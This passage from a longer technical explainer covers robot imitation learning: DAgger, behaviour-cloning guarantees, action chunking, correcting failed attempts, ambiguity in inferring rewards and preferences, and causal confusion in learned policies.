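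The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The teacher always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner sometimes ended up pressed against one and stayed there, because it had no example of getting away.

Repeating a flawless demonstration doesn't teach a robot to correct its errors. Let $x$ be the cup's sideways distance from the teacher's path and $u$ the policy's sideways correction. In a flawless demonstration, $x$ and $u are always 0. A policy with $u = -0.5x$ brings a stray cup back to the path, while one with $u = +0.5x$ pushes it further away. Both output 0 when $x$ is 0, so both get a perfect training score whether the robot sees one flawless demonstration or a thousand.

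A demonstration in which the cup strays two centimetres and the teacher brings it back would rule out the second policy. People's movements usually wobble a little, so real demonstrations contain some corrections like this, but a careful teacher provides fewer of them than a clumsy one who recovers well.

### Asking the teacher about the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher gives advice about the situations that the robot actually gets into:

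1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and a computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task with this policy and records every situation it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. For each recorded situation, the teacher supplies the action they would have taken.
4. The computer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
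5. Robot and teacher repeat steps 2 to 4. At the end, the developers keep whichever policy does best in a separate test.

In early rounds, the teacher can take control for randomly chosen steps. Otherwise a poor policy may fill the dataset with hundreds of nearly identical failures, such as Mario standing against the same wall.

With one lap of new data per round, the kart trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. A kart trained with SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that mixes several policies at random, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario experiment, DAgger's best policy covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long.

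DAgger's guarantee is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

$\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations from $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

To see where $uT\epsilon_N$ comes from, imagine the teacher performing the whole task, then the robot performing the first step and the teacher the rest, then the robot performing the first two steps, and so on. Each change replaces one of the teacher's actions with one of the robot's, and a wrong action makes the result worse by at most $u$. Each of the $T$ changes therefore worsens the expected result by at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake.

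In the 100-step example with a 1% error rate, the term is 1 if a mistake takes one step to correct and 5 if it takes five. If the robot drops the cup and it smashes, even the teacher can't recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

The guarantee also assumes that some policy in the chosen family can imitate the teacher well in all the collected situations, and that the training error is *strongly convex*, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The convexity condition held for the kart's controller but doesn't hold for neural networks. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, even with unlimited attempts in each round.

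Step 3 is awkward with a real robot because a person has to choose the arm's next movement from a recorded image, without seeing what that movement does. Many robotics teams therefore use a variation in which a person watches the robot and takes the controls when it goes wrong.

### Does a longer task need more demonstrations?

Ross and Bagnell's bound starts from a given error rate per step, but a developer starts from a number of demonstrations, $n$. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) worked out how large $n$ has to be as tasks get longer, for behavioural cloning in its usual log-probability form. They found that under certain conditions $n$ needn't grow at all.

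The argument concerns the chance that the robot and teacher disagree at least once during an attempt. This chance is the same whether the teacher acts while the robot predicts or the robot acts while the teacher says what it would do, because both attempts follow the same path until the first disagreement. So if the robot is unlikely to disagree with the teacher on the teacher's path, it is equally unlikely to do so on its own attempts, without a factor of $T$.

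If the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and $R$, disagreement can cost the robot at most $R$. Write $G$ for the expected total reward and $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies that training can choose from. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a task that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, $R$ is 1, and the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the task's length. With a million possible policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations would keep the robot's success rate within ten percentage points of the teacher's, whether the task took 100 steps or 10,000. If the robot could earn up to 1 at every step, $R$ would equal $T$, and the number of demonstrations would have to grow in proportion to the task's length rather than its square.

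The theorem requires that the teacher's exact policy is among the candidates and that the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. The result also depends on using one policy for the whole task, as a single neural network usually does. With a separate policy for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, so the quadratic growth can return and DAgger can still help. For policies that share their parameters across steps, Foster and colleagues prove that asking the teacher what to do during the robot's attempts brings no general improvement.

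In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, policies trained on longer tasks did no worse for a given number of demonstrations. DAgger's success on the kart track needn't contradict this. The kart's controller was a weighted sum of pixel colours, which probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly, so it wouldn't have met the theorem's first requirement.

### Why continuous movements are harder

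A robot arm chooses joint angles and positions from a continuous range, so its prediction will almost never match the teacher's action exactly. By Foster and colleagues' measure, robot and teacher therefore disagree in practically every attempt, and the bound gives no protection. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that tiny inaccuracies can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a *stable* system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself.

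A simplified example shows how. Suppose that the cup's distance from the path halves at each step if the robot does nothing. The learned policy, however, has a slightly wrong reaction to being off the path and adds $0.55x$. The distance at the next step is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.55\,x_t = 1.05\,x_t,$$

so one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps. The teacher never strayed far enough to show the right reaction, and on the teacher's path the policy's error is close to zero.

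Simchowitz and colleagues show that for some stable systems, the robot's error when it acts on its own is at least of the order of $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the teacher's recordings, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of time steps. Their proof uses pairs of systems in which the reaction that steadies one destabilises the other. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations which of the two it is dealing with. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the teacher.

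The result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy without memory, whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. This includes inverse reinforcement learning, unless the robot also practises. If the system is unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm, the error can grow exponentially with any kind of policy. Ordinary behavioural cloning is sufficient if the demonstrations spread out enough around the path and the teacher's own reactions keep the system steady.

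These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that hanging up a cup is one of them. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its losses didn't grow with the length of the task.

### Why it helps to predict several movements at once

Many robot policies, including the Toyota group's, output a short sequence of movements at once, which roboticists call an *action chunk*.

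Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of the difficult systems from their proof. A network trained on squared error to choose one action at a time drifted badly. A diffusion policy drifted less, and executing four or eight actions in a row reduced the drift further. By the end, though, doing nothing had kept the system closer to the teacher's path than any learned policy had, because the system settled down when left alone.

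In the cup example, the harm comes from repeating a bad reaction at every step. If the robot instead executes eight actions without looking, and only the first contains the bad reaction, its distance from the path grows by 5% and then halves seven times, ending at less than 1% of its starting value.

The robot also makes fewer decisions. Over 100 steps, it chooses about 13 sequences of eight movements instead of 100 single movements. If each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake falls from 63% to 12%. This overstates the benefit somewhat, since eight movements are harder to predict than one.

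The disadvantage is that the robot can't react while a sequence is running. At ten steps a second, it would take up to 0.8 seconds to respond to a slipping cup. HOST runs small movements in batches of 32 and can respond to a moved object only between batches. Long sequences are also dangerous in unstable systems, where a deviation grows between observations.

### Learning from corrections and practice

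A robot that attempts the task can get information that the demonstrations lack. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence combines such practice with human corrections. The method, RECAP, starts from a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, people record whether it succeeded, and in some attempts an expert takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.

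A second network, the *value function*, learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. Every step has a reward of −1, success adds nothing, and failure brings a large penalty. The *advantage* of a stretch of $N$ steps is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $V(o_t)$ is the value of the situation at time $t$. Suppose the value function estimates that a robot making coffee is 40 steps from success, so $V = -40$. Ten steps later the estimate is 25. The advantage is $-10 - 25 + 40 = +5$, which means that the robot got five steps further than expected. If it fumbled and is now 90 steps away, the advantage is −60.

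Amin and colleagues then train the policy on all the data, good and bad. Each example has a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is working, the label is normally positive, so the policy produces the kind of movement associated with better progress.

In making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robot more than doubled its successes per hour and cut its failure rate by about half. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. These results come from practice and corrections together.

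Amin and colleagues doubt that DAgger's corrections are enough in practice, though in theory they should be. Taking over from a moving robot disrupts it, experts correct it inconsistently, and their corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot something it wouldn't have found by itself.

### Correcting failures without a teacher

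RECAP's labels can mark a failed movement as bad, but they don't provide a better one unless a person intervened or the robot succeeded elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to generate the better movement in *Learning from Failure*. Their method, *Dynamics-Guided Action Correction* (DGAC), uses models trained largely on human video to do roughly what the teacher does in DAgger's third step.

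They train three models on about a million samples from videos of people. The first is a policy, the second is a *dynamics model* that predicts how the scene will look after a given series of movements, and the third estimates how close a scene is to success. The robot then spends three hours trying simple interactions without teleoperation, so that the team can adapt the last two models to its body. For each task, the team also fine-tunes the policy on 25 teleoperated demonstrations.

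The robot next attempts the task 20 times. For each situation in a failed attempt, a program searches the successful ones for a moment that looks similar and is about equally close to completion. It doesn't simply copy what the robot did then, because the objects may be in slightly different places. The policy refines random numbers into movements, much as a diffusion policy does, and DGAC blends two directions of adjustment:

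$$v = (1-w)\,v_{\text{now}} + w\,v_{\text{success}}.$$

The first direction is the policy's output in the failed situation, and the second is its output in the successful one. Random weights $w$ between 0.1 and 1 give different candidate movements. The dynamics model predicts the result of each, and the candidate with the highest estimated value replaces the failed movement in the training data. The team retrains the policy and repeats the process once.

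Over seven tasks on two kinds of robot, the average success rate rose from 40% to 81%. On the five tasks for a mobile robot, it went from 41.3% to 76% after one round and 85.3% after two, with 75 trials for each figure. The starting policy had only the 25 demonstrations per task, however, so part of the gain could come simply from having more robot data. To check this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained other policies on the same two rounds of attempts:

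| What replaced the failed movements | Success on five tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing; training used advantage labels only | 62.7% |
| The movement from the similar successful moment | 58.7% |
| A random DGAC candidate | 52.0% |
| The candidate with the highest predicted value | 85.3% |

The first and last rows represent 47 and 64 successes in 75 trials, and their Wilson intervals (51% to 73% and 76% to 92%) don't overlap. Badly chosen corrections did more harm than good.

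RISE, another 2026 method, extends RECAP by using a video generator to simulate attempts. It reached 76% without human corrections, close enough to DGAC that chance could explain the difference. DGAC also improved the robot-pretrained π0.5 from 62.7% to 88%.

The team tested the corrections by putting the robot back into 30 situations where it had failed. It recovered 19 times with the highest-ranked candidate, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest. Pretraining on human video made a considerable difference. Without it, the final success rate on the five tasks was only 52%.

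DGAC works best before the robot has drifted far. Chen, Zhang and colleagues sorted 37 failed attempts by how each first went wrong. In 14 of them, the gripper was still near a successful path, within about 3 cm on average, and all 14 yielded corrections for training. Of the 15 with larger deviations, 10 did, because the program less often found a similar successful attempt to work from. People still had to reset the scene and judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

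In the other eight attempts, the scene had changed so that the robot could no longer complete the task. The program should have rejected all images of these scenes, but it used 18% of them for training. Those images made up about 7% of all the corrections, so the policy was learning some responses to situations where no movement could have completed the task.

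## What does a single demonstration leave undetermined?

A robot can follow its teacher's path exactly and still have learned the wrong task. Suppose a teacher takes a red cup from the left of a table and puts it on a blue plate at the right. The robot may have learned to pick up the red thing, the cup, or whatever is furthest left, and to put it on the blue thing, the plate, or whatever is furthest right. Three rules for the object and three for the target give nine possible tasks, all of which lead to the same movement on this table.

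A thousand repetitions still leave nine readings, because each one predicts every repetition. A different demonstration is much more useful:

| Demonstration | Object rules that still fit | Target rules that still fit | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup at the left goes on a blue plate at the right | Red, cup, leftmost | Blue, plate, rightmost | 9 |
| The same, a thousand times | Red, cup, leftmost | Blue, plate, rightmost | 9 |
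| Green cup from the middle goes on a blue plate at the left | Cup | Blue, plate | 2 |
| A cup goes on a white plate | Cup | Plate | 1 |

More generally, let $H$ be the set of rules a learner could adopt. After a set of demonstrations $D$, the rules that remain are

$$H(D) = \{h \in H : h \text{ predicts the teacher's choice in every demonstration in } D\}.$$

A new demonstration rules out a wrong rule only if that rule predicts a different choice from the teacher's. Suppose $M$ wrong rules fit the first demonstration, and each has an even chance of matching the teacher's choice whenever somebody rearranges the table. After $n$ rearrangements, about $M/2^n$ wrong rules are left, so ten rearrangements would reduce a thousand wrong rules to about one. This assumes that the matches are independent, which they often aren't. If every cup in a kitchen is red, for example, moving the cups around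 will never show whether the teacher picks one because it is red or because it is a cup.

Repetition does provide evidence against rules that leave something to chance, such as "put anything on anything", which the demonstrations in the table also fit. If a spoon always lies next to the cup and the teacher picks between them at random, the chance of picking the cup ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten repetitions are therefore good evidence that the teacher isn't choosing at random, though they can't show whether the teacher chose the cup for its colour or its shape.

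Training produces a policy even when the demonstrations fit several rules, and that policy may follow a wrong one. Pan and colleagues' single-path policy, for example, treated the starting position as part of the task. The next section covers measurements of such shortcuts in robot policies.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer the teacher's goal, in the form of a reward, but it has the same problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. One of them is always a reward of zero for everything, because then no behaviour scores better than the teacher's.

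Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which rewards fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for a world with a finite number of states. Let $R$ be a list with one reward per state. Let $P_a$ be a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the same table for the actions the teacher chooses. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The total reward that the teacher can expect from each state is then

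$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi R + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The teacher's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,V \ge 0.$$

The condition is that no other action leads to anything better than the teacher's choice. Suppose the teacher puts the cup on the plate but could have put it on a shelf, and the cup stays where it is put. The condition is then $R(\text{plate}) \ge R(\text{shelf})$. Rewards of 10 and 0 satisfy it, as do 10 and 9, or 0 and −5. The demonstration therefore doesn't distinguish a teacher who slightly prefers the plate from one who strongly dislikes cups on the shelf.

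Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a teacher with reward $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the robot needs to calculate from the reward, such as the best policy. If the true reward is $R^*$, the data are sufficient when every reward $R'$ satisfies

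$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

Doubling all the rewards passes this test because the best policy stays the same. So does a bonus for progress of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are successive states and $\Phi$ could measure how close the cup is to the plate. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

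because each term cancels part of the next. The total depends only on the starting state, which the robot can't change, so the bonus never alters which policy is best.

Other differences between rewards are harmless only while the robot works in the teacher's surroundings. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations put no limits on the reward for an event that couldn't have happened. If the teacher's table has a raised rim, cups can't slide off it, and the demonstrations don't show how bad a fall would be. On a table without a rim, two rewards that led to the same behaviour on the teacher's table may lead the robot to take very different amounts of care.

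A robot that stays in the same surroundings may not need to learn the true reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a learner that performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's reward, even though it may never recover that reward. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of cups delivered, drops spilled and seconds taken, a robot that matches the teacher's average on all three gets the same average reward whatever the weights are.

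### Changing the surroundings to find the goal

An observer has to watch the teacher in different surroundings to discover its goal. Amin and Singh use the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, but a second square, $y$, could also carry a small reward if it lies on one of the shortest routes to $x$. Moving the walls can show which is true. In their last maze, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away.

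The agent's choice also sets a lower bound on $R(y)$ relative to $R(x)$. If the agent stays on the square it reaches and keeps collecting the reward there, choosing $y$ implies $\gamma^4R(y) \ge \gamma^{11}R(x)$, or $R(y) \ge \gamma^7R(x)$. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, $y$ must be worth at least 21% as much as $x$.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign an agent's surroundings needs few experiments to learn how much the agent values each state. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and halves the candidates for the best state each round. The same procedure finds the worst state. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 100 states, seven rounds find the best, seven find the worst,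 and another seven place all the others to within 1% of the range between them.

This works only if the agent chooses perfectly and the experimenter controls what every action does. Amin and Singh accept that such control is unrealistic, but their simulations show how little a single setting reveals. On a 100-square grid with rewards from 0 to 10, the best method using observations from just one maze got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5.

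Changing the teacher's patience can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study teachers who usually, but not always, choose the better action. They show that demonstrations under two different discounts help to pin down the reward, as do demonstrations in sufficiently different surroundings. A teacher might leave the cup on the nearest surface when in a hurry, but carry it to the plate when there is time to spare. Together, the two demonstrations show that the plate is worth some extra time, but not an unlimited amount.

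### Was that a goal or a mistake?

Teachers don't always act in the way that best achieves their goals. Random slips average out over many demonstrations, but people also repeat the same mistakes. If a teacher knocks the cup against the plate every time, the robot can't tell from the recordings whether the knock is part of the task.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. People recognise this as bad planning. A program that assumes the student is rational apart from random errors can't correct for the bad planning, and one that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

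Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner is everything that turns what a person wants into what they do, including their mistakes. A pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For the teacher with the cup, all of these pairs fit:

| What the teacher wants | How the teacher chooses actions |
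|---|---|
| The cup on the plate | Well |
| The cup anywhere except on the plate | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine |
| To make exactly these movements | Perfectly |

Any reward is consistent with any behaviour, because the teacher could be ignoring the reward and following a routine. Watching the teacher in more places doesn't help, since the routine could cover those places too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, the learner already knows what the teacher would do in every situation and still can't tell what the teacher wants.

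Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and planner together. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanation that the teacher wants nothing and follows a routine adds only a few lines to that program, so it's among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so the explanation that the teacher hates having the cup on the plate, and is terrible at avoiding it, is about as simple as the sensible one.

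Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the simplest ones. They argue this partly because a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

This part of the argument is open to doubt. Any program that reproduces a person's behaviour must include the effects of their biases, so those details lengthen every explanation. The shortest program might well be one that represents what the person wants and how they go wrong. Explaining the behaviour as a routine would then take a slightly longer program, because it would need the same program to generate the routine. The argument would also cause a problem in physics, because it would let someone replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. Defenders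 can answer that a program can reproduce a bias without labelling it as one. For example, it can generate a person's shopping without identifying which purchases were mistakes.

The objection does less to rule out the reversed explanation. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, three extra bits make it eight times less likely, so simplicity could favour the sensible version somewhat. But the size of the difference, and even its direction, depends on the programming language, which makes simplicity a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants a cup on a plate.

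People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Shah and colleagues tested a program with some assumptions of this kind built in. Both versions assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also assumed that the person is close to optimal, and the other that their reward is already known for some of the tasks. When some rewards are known, a neural network first learns from those tasks how the person turns goals into actions. The program then holds that network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain what the person does on the other tasks.

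Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people in small grid worlds, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward. Learning a person's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

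A robot can't learn from the movements alone which outcomes count as failures. Developers usually avoid this problem by selecting competent teachers or discarding bad demonstrations. They can also label outcomes as successes or failures, as in RECAP.

### Why more information can make a learner worse

A robot can also copy a competent teacher and respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Both see the road, but one also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the network that sees the light performs badly when driving. It has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as a cause.

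The rule "brake if the light was on a moment ago" scores well in training. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames in which the driver brakes five times, for a second or two each time. The rule is wrong only on the 10 frames where the driver starts or stops braking, so it is 99% accurate. But a car that isn't braking when it starts to follow the rule will never brake.

This is a form of distribution shift, but it can happen before the robot goes off course. In the recordings, the driver controls the brake and therefore the light. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer provides information about the road.

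The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and three Atari games. They trained networks with and without the teacher's previous action as an input, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network given this action predicted the teacher's moves better in recordings kept out of training, but scored fewer points when it played.

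They also cite driving results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, from a realistic video game. One network saw where the car had been, and the other didn't:

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting unseen driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the difference in collisions is less certain than the difference in distance. Something other than causal confusion may have made the history harmful, since nobody in this experiment checked which cues the network was using. But causal confusion would produce this pattern of better predictions and worse driving.

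A robot arm's joint readings can act like the dashboard. They show that the gripper is closed just after the teacher has closed it, so the rule "keep the gripper closed if it's closed" predicts most of a demonstration. Designers can't always leave such readings out, because a policy needs information about the past to estimate how fast a pedestrian is walking or detect whether a cup has begun to slip.

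### Finding the real cause

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which one works. Let $X$ be a list of $n$ features of the scene, and let $G$ be a list of $n$ ones and zeros that says which features the policy may use. A single network learns all the policies together:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\bigl([X \odot G,\; G]\bigr).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its one or zero, which erases the features the policy is not allowed to use. The network $f_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, also receives $G$, so it can distinguish an erased feature from one whose value is zero. During training, a computer picks $G$ at random for each example.

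If the only features are "pedestrian ahead" and "brake light on", $G$ has four versions. The version that uses only the light looks excellent on the recordings but never starts to brake on the road. One way to choose among the versions is therefore to let each one drive and record its total reward.

With 30 features there are about a billion versions, too many to try. De Haan and colleagues instead assume that each feature makes a separate contribution to success. After each attempt, they fit a weight $w_i$ for every feature $i$ by linear regression, and then choose the next version with probability

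$$p(G) \propto e^{\,w_1G_1 + w_2G_2 + \dots + w_nG_n}.$$

Features that tend to be present in successful attempts get higher weights, so the program uses them more often. For the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. It also improved all three game policies, and for two of them it removed the whole disadvantage of seeing the previous action.

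The program can also collect situations, pick those where the different versions of the policy disagree most, and ask the teacher what they would do. A scene with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off is ideal, because the answer depends on which of the two matters. DAgger can also correct the error, but it asks about whatever situations the robot happens to reach. It needed hundreds of questions for the car and tens of thousands for the hopping robot to match de Haan and colleagues' method.

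Asking the teacher didn't help on the Atari games, probably because agreeing with the teacher isn't the same as scoring points. Both approaches also need features that correspond to separate things in the world, but a camera image is just a grid of pixels, so the team used another network to divide the game images into 30 or 50 features. When they deliberately mixed up the features of the hill-climbing task, the score fell from −137 to −145 with practice attempts and from −140 to −165 with questions to the teacher. They tested the remedy only in simplified settings and left realistic ones to future work.

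The cause of the teacher's action may also be missing from the recording. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake light as a case of a hidden common cause, in which a hazard on the road makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. If the hazard isn't in the recording, ignoring the light isn't enough for the car to learn when to brake. Similarly, a teacher may put a cup down early because it's hot, which the video won't show.

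Learning a reward doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments by Tien and colleagues in which a program learned the reward for three robot tasks from people's comparisons between pairs of attempts. Causal confusion appeared even with many comparisons. When the human demonstrations were designed to teach, the program needed fewer examples, but it could still pick up the wrong cause.

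### What children and apes take from a demonstration

Animals and children face the same ambiguity, and psychologists have tried to work out which parts of a demonstration they use. In 1987, Tomasello and colleagues showed young chimpanzees how to get food with a tool. The chimpanzees didn't copy the demonstrator's actions, and the researchers concluded that the animals had learned that the tool could be used to get food.

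Such behaviour is called emulation, but the term covers several different inferences. An observer may want the same result without considering what the demonstrator intended, or may work out the goal and then find another way to reach it. It may reproduce how an object moved, or only learn what the object can do. If a chimpanzee sees a banana pulled in with a stick and then uses the stick, any of these could explain its behaviour.

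In a "ghost" demonstration, the apparatus moves without anyone touching it. Chimpanzees failed to copy these demonstrations in studies published in 2006 and 2007 but succeeded in one from 2008. Dogs succeeded in a 2009 study. The failures are hard to interpret because an object that moves by itself may distract or frighten an animal that is able to learn.

Reindl and colleagues found in 2017 that children don't always need information about actions to copy a solution. Young children could copy the solution to a construction task from the finished object alone, even though children couldn't produce that solution on their own. To do this, a child has to assume that the object's design is worth reproducing, which can't be determined from the object itself.

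Robots already make some of these inferences, though usually because engineers have decided in advance which one to make:

| What the observer infers | In the cup example | How robots do it |
|---|---|---|
| The result is worth reproducing | The cup should end up on the plate | Engineers reward the robot for reaching the final state |
| The object's motion matters | The cup should approach the plate from above | *Human2Any* and Perceive-Simulate-Imitate copy the object's path |
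| An object allows certain uses | The cup can be lifted by its handle | Networks learn from simulated attempts which grasps work |
| The teacher has a further purpose | The table should stay dry | Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward, given assumptions about the teacher |

Call and Carpenter predicted in 2001 that emulation would be harder to teach to robots than imitation. This no longer looks right for copying an object's motion, which *Human2Any* does from video. Inferring a purpose beyond that motion is still difficult, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

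People don't always share the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A robot built with one culture's assumptions could therefore misread a teacher from another. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite 1974 work by Slovic and Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

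### Asking, telling and pointing out

A well-chosen second demonstration can resolve ambiguity that repeating the first one can't. Suppose a robot has seen the red cup go onto the blue plate, and nine readings remain because the object could have been chosen for being leftmost, red or a cup, and the target for being rightmost, blue or a plate. Someone now sets out a yellow fork at the far left, a red spoon, a green cup, a blue tray, a white plate and, at the far right, a wooden board. Each reading leads to a different combination of object and target, so one demonstration on this table identifies the right reading.

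De Haan and colleagues' disagreement score provides a way to find such arrangements automatically. For a situation $X$, it is

$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_G(X),\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X))\bigr],$$

where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the average of all the policies and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score is zero if every policy would do the same thing, as all nine do on the original table. It's high when they would do different things. But it can only compare the readings that the program has considered. If the teacher chose the cup because it was dirty, and no policy uses dirt as a feature, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

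Questions also take up the teacher's time. The robot can instead act on its best guess, and the teacher gives a new demonstration only when its behaviour is surprising. Researchers have studied how to keep the number of such surprises small over a series of tasks. This approach is more convenient when a wrong guess would misplace a cup than when it would break one. HOST asks only in a limited way, by requesting new videos, and never asks what a video meant.

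Where the teacher looks is another possible clue. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of people's gaze to reduce causal confusion in imitation learning. A driver who is about to brake looks at the pedestrian, not the dashboard, so gaze could help a robot tell which of them prompted the braking. Gaze would be less useful for the red cup, because someone who looks at the cup looks at its colour and shape at the same time.

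Language can resolve that ambiguity without a second demonstration. "Put the cup on the plate" selects one of the nine readings, provided the robot can connect the words with the objects. Vision-language-action models receive such an instruction with every task. The words still leave out many details, such as how fast to move or which way the handle should point, some of which a demonstration can supply. But if a red cup on the table always comes with the same sentence in training, a network can predict the right movement from the picture alone and may never learn to use the words.

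Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, use language to give a robot the conditions on which success depends. Their example is moving a bowl into a drawer. Let $B$ mean that the arm makes the carrying motion, $G$ that the grip holds, and $O$ that the drawer is open. The bowl moves with the arm ($D$) and ends up in the drawer ($Y$) according to

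$$D = B \wedge G, \qquad Y = D \wedge O,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". When the attempt succeeds, all three conditions hold, and losing any of them would have changed the outcome. A robot that remembers only "bowl in drawer" has lost this information. If the arm moves but the grip fails, the failed grip is enough to explain why the bowl stayed behind. A failed attempt can therefore isolate a condition that a successful one leaves mixed up with the others.

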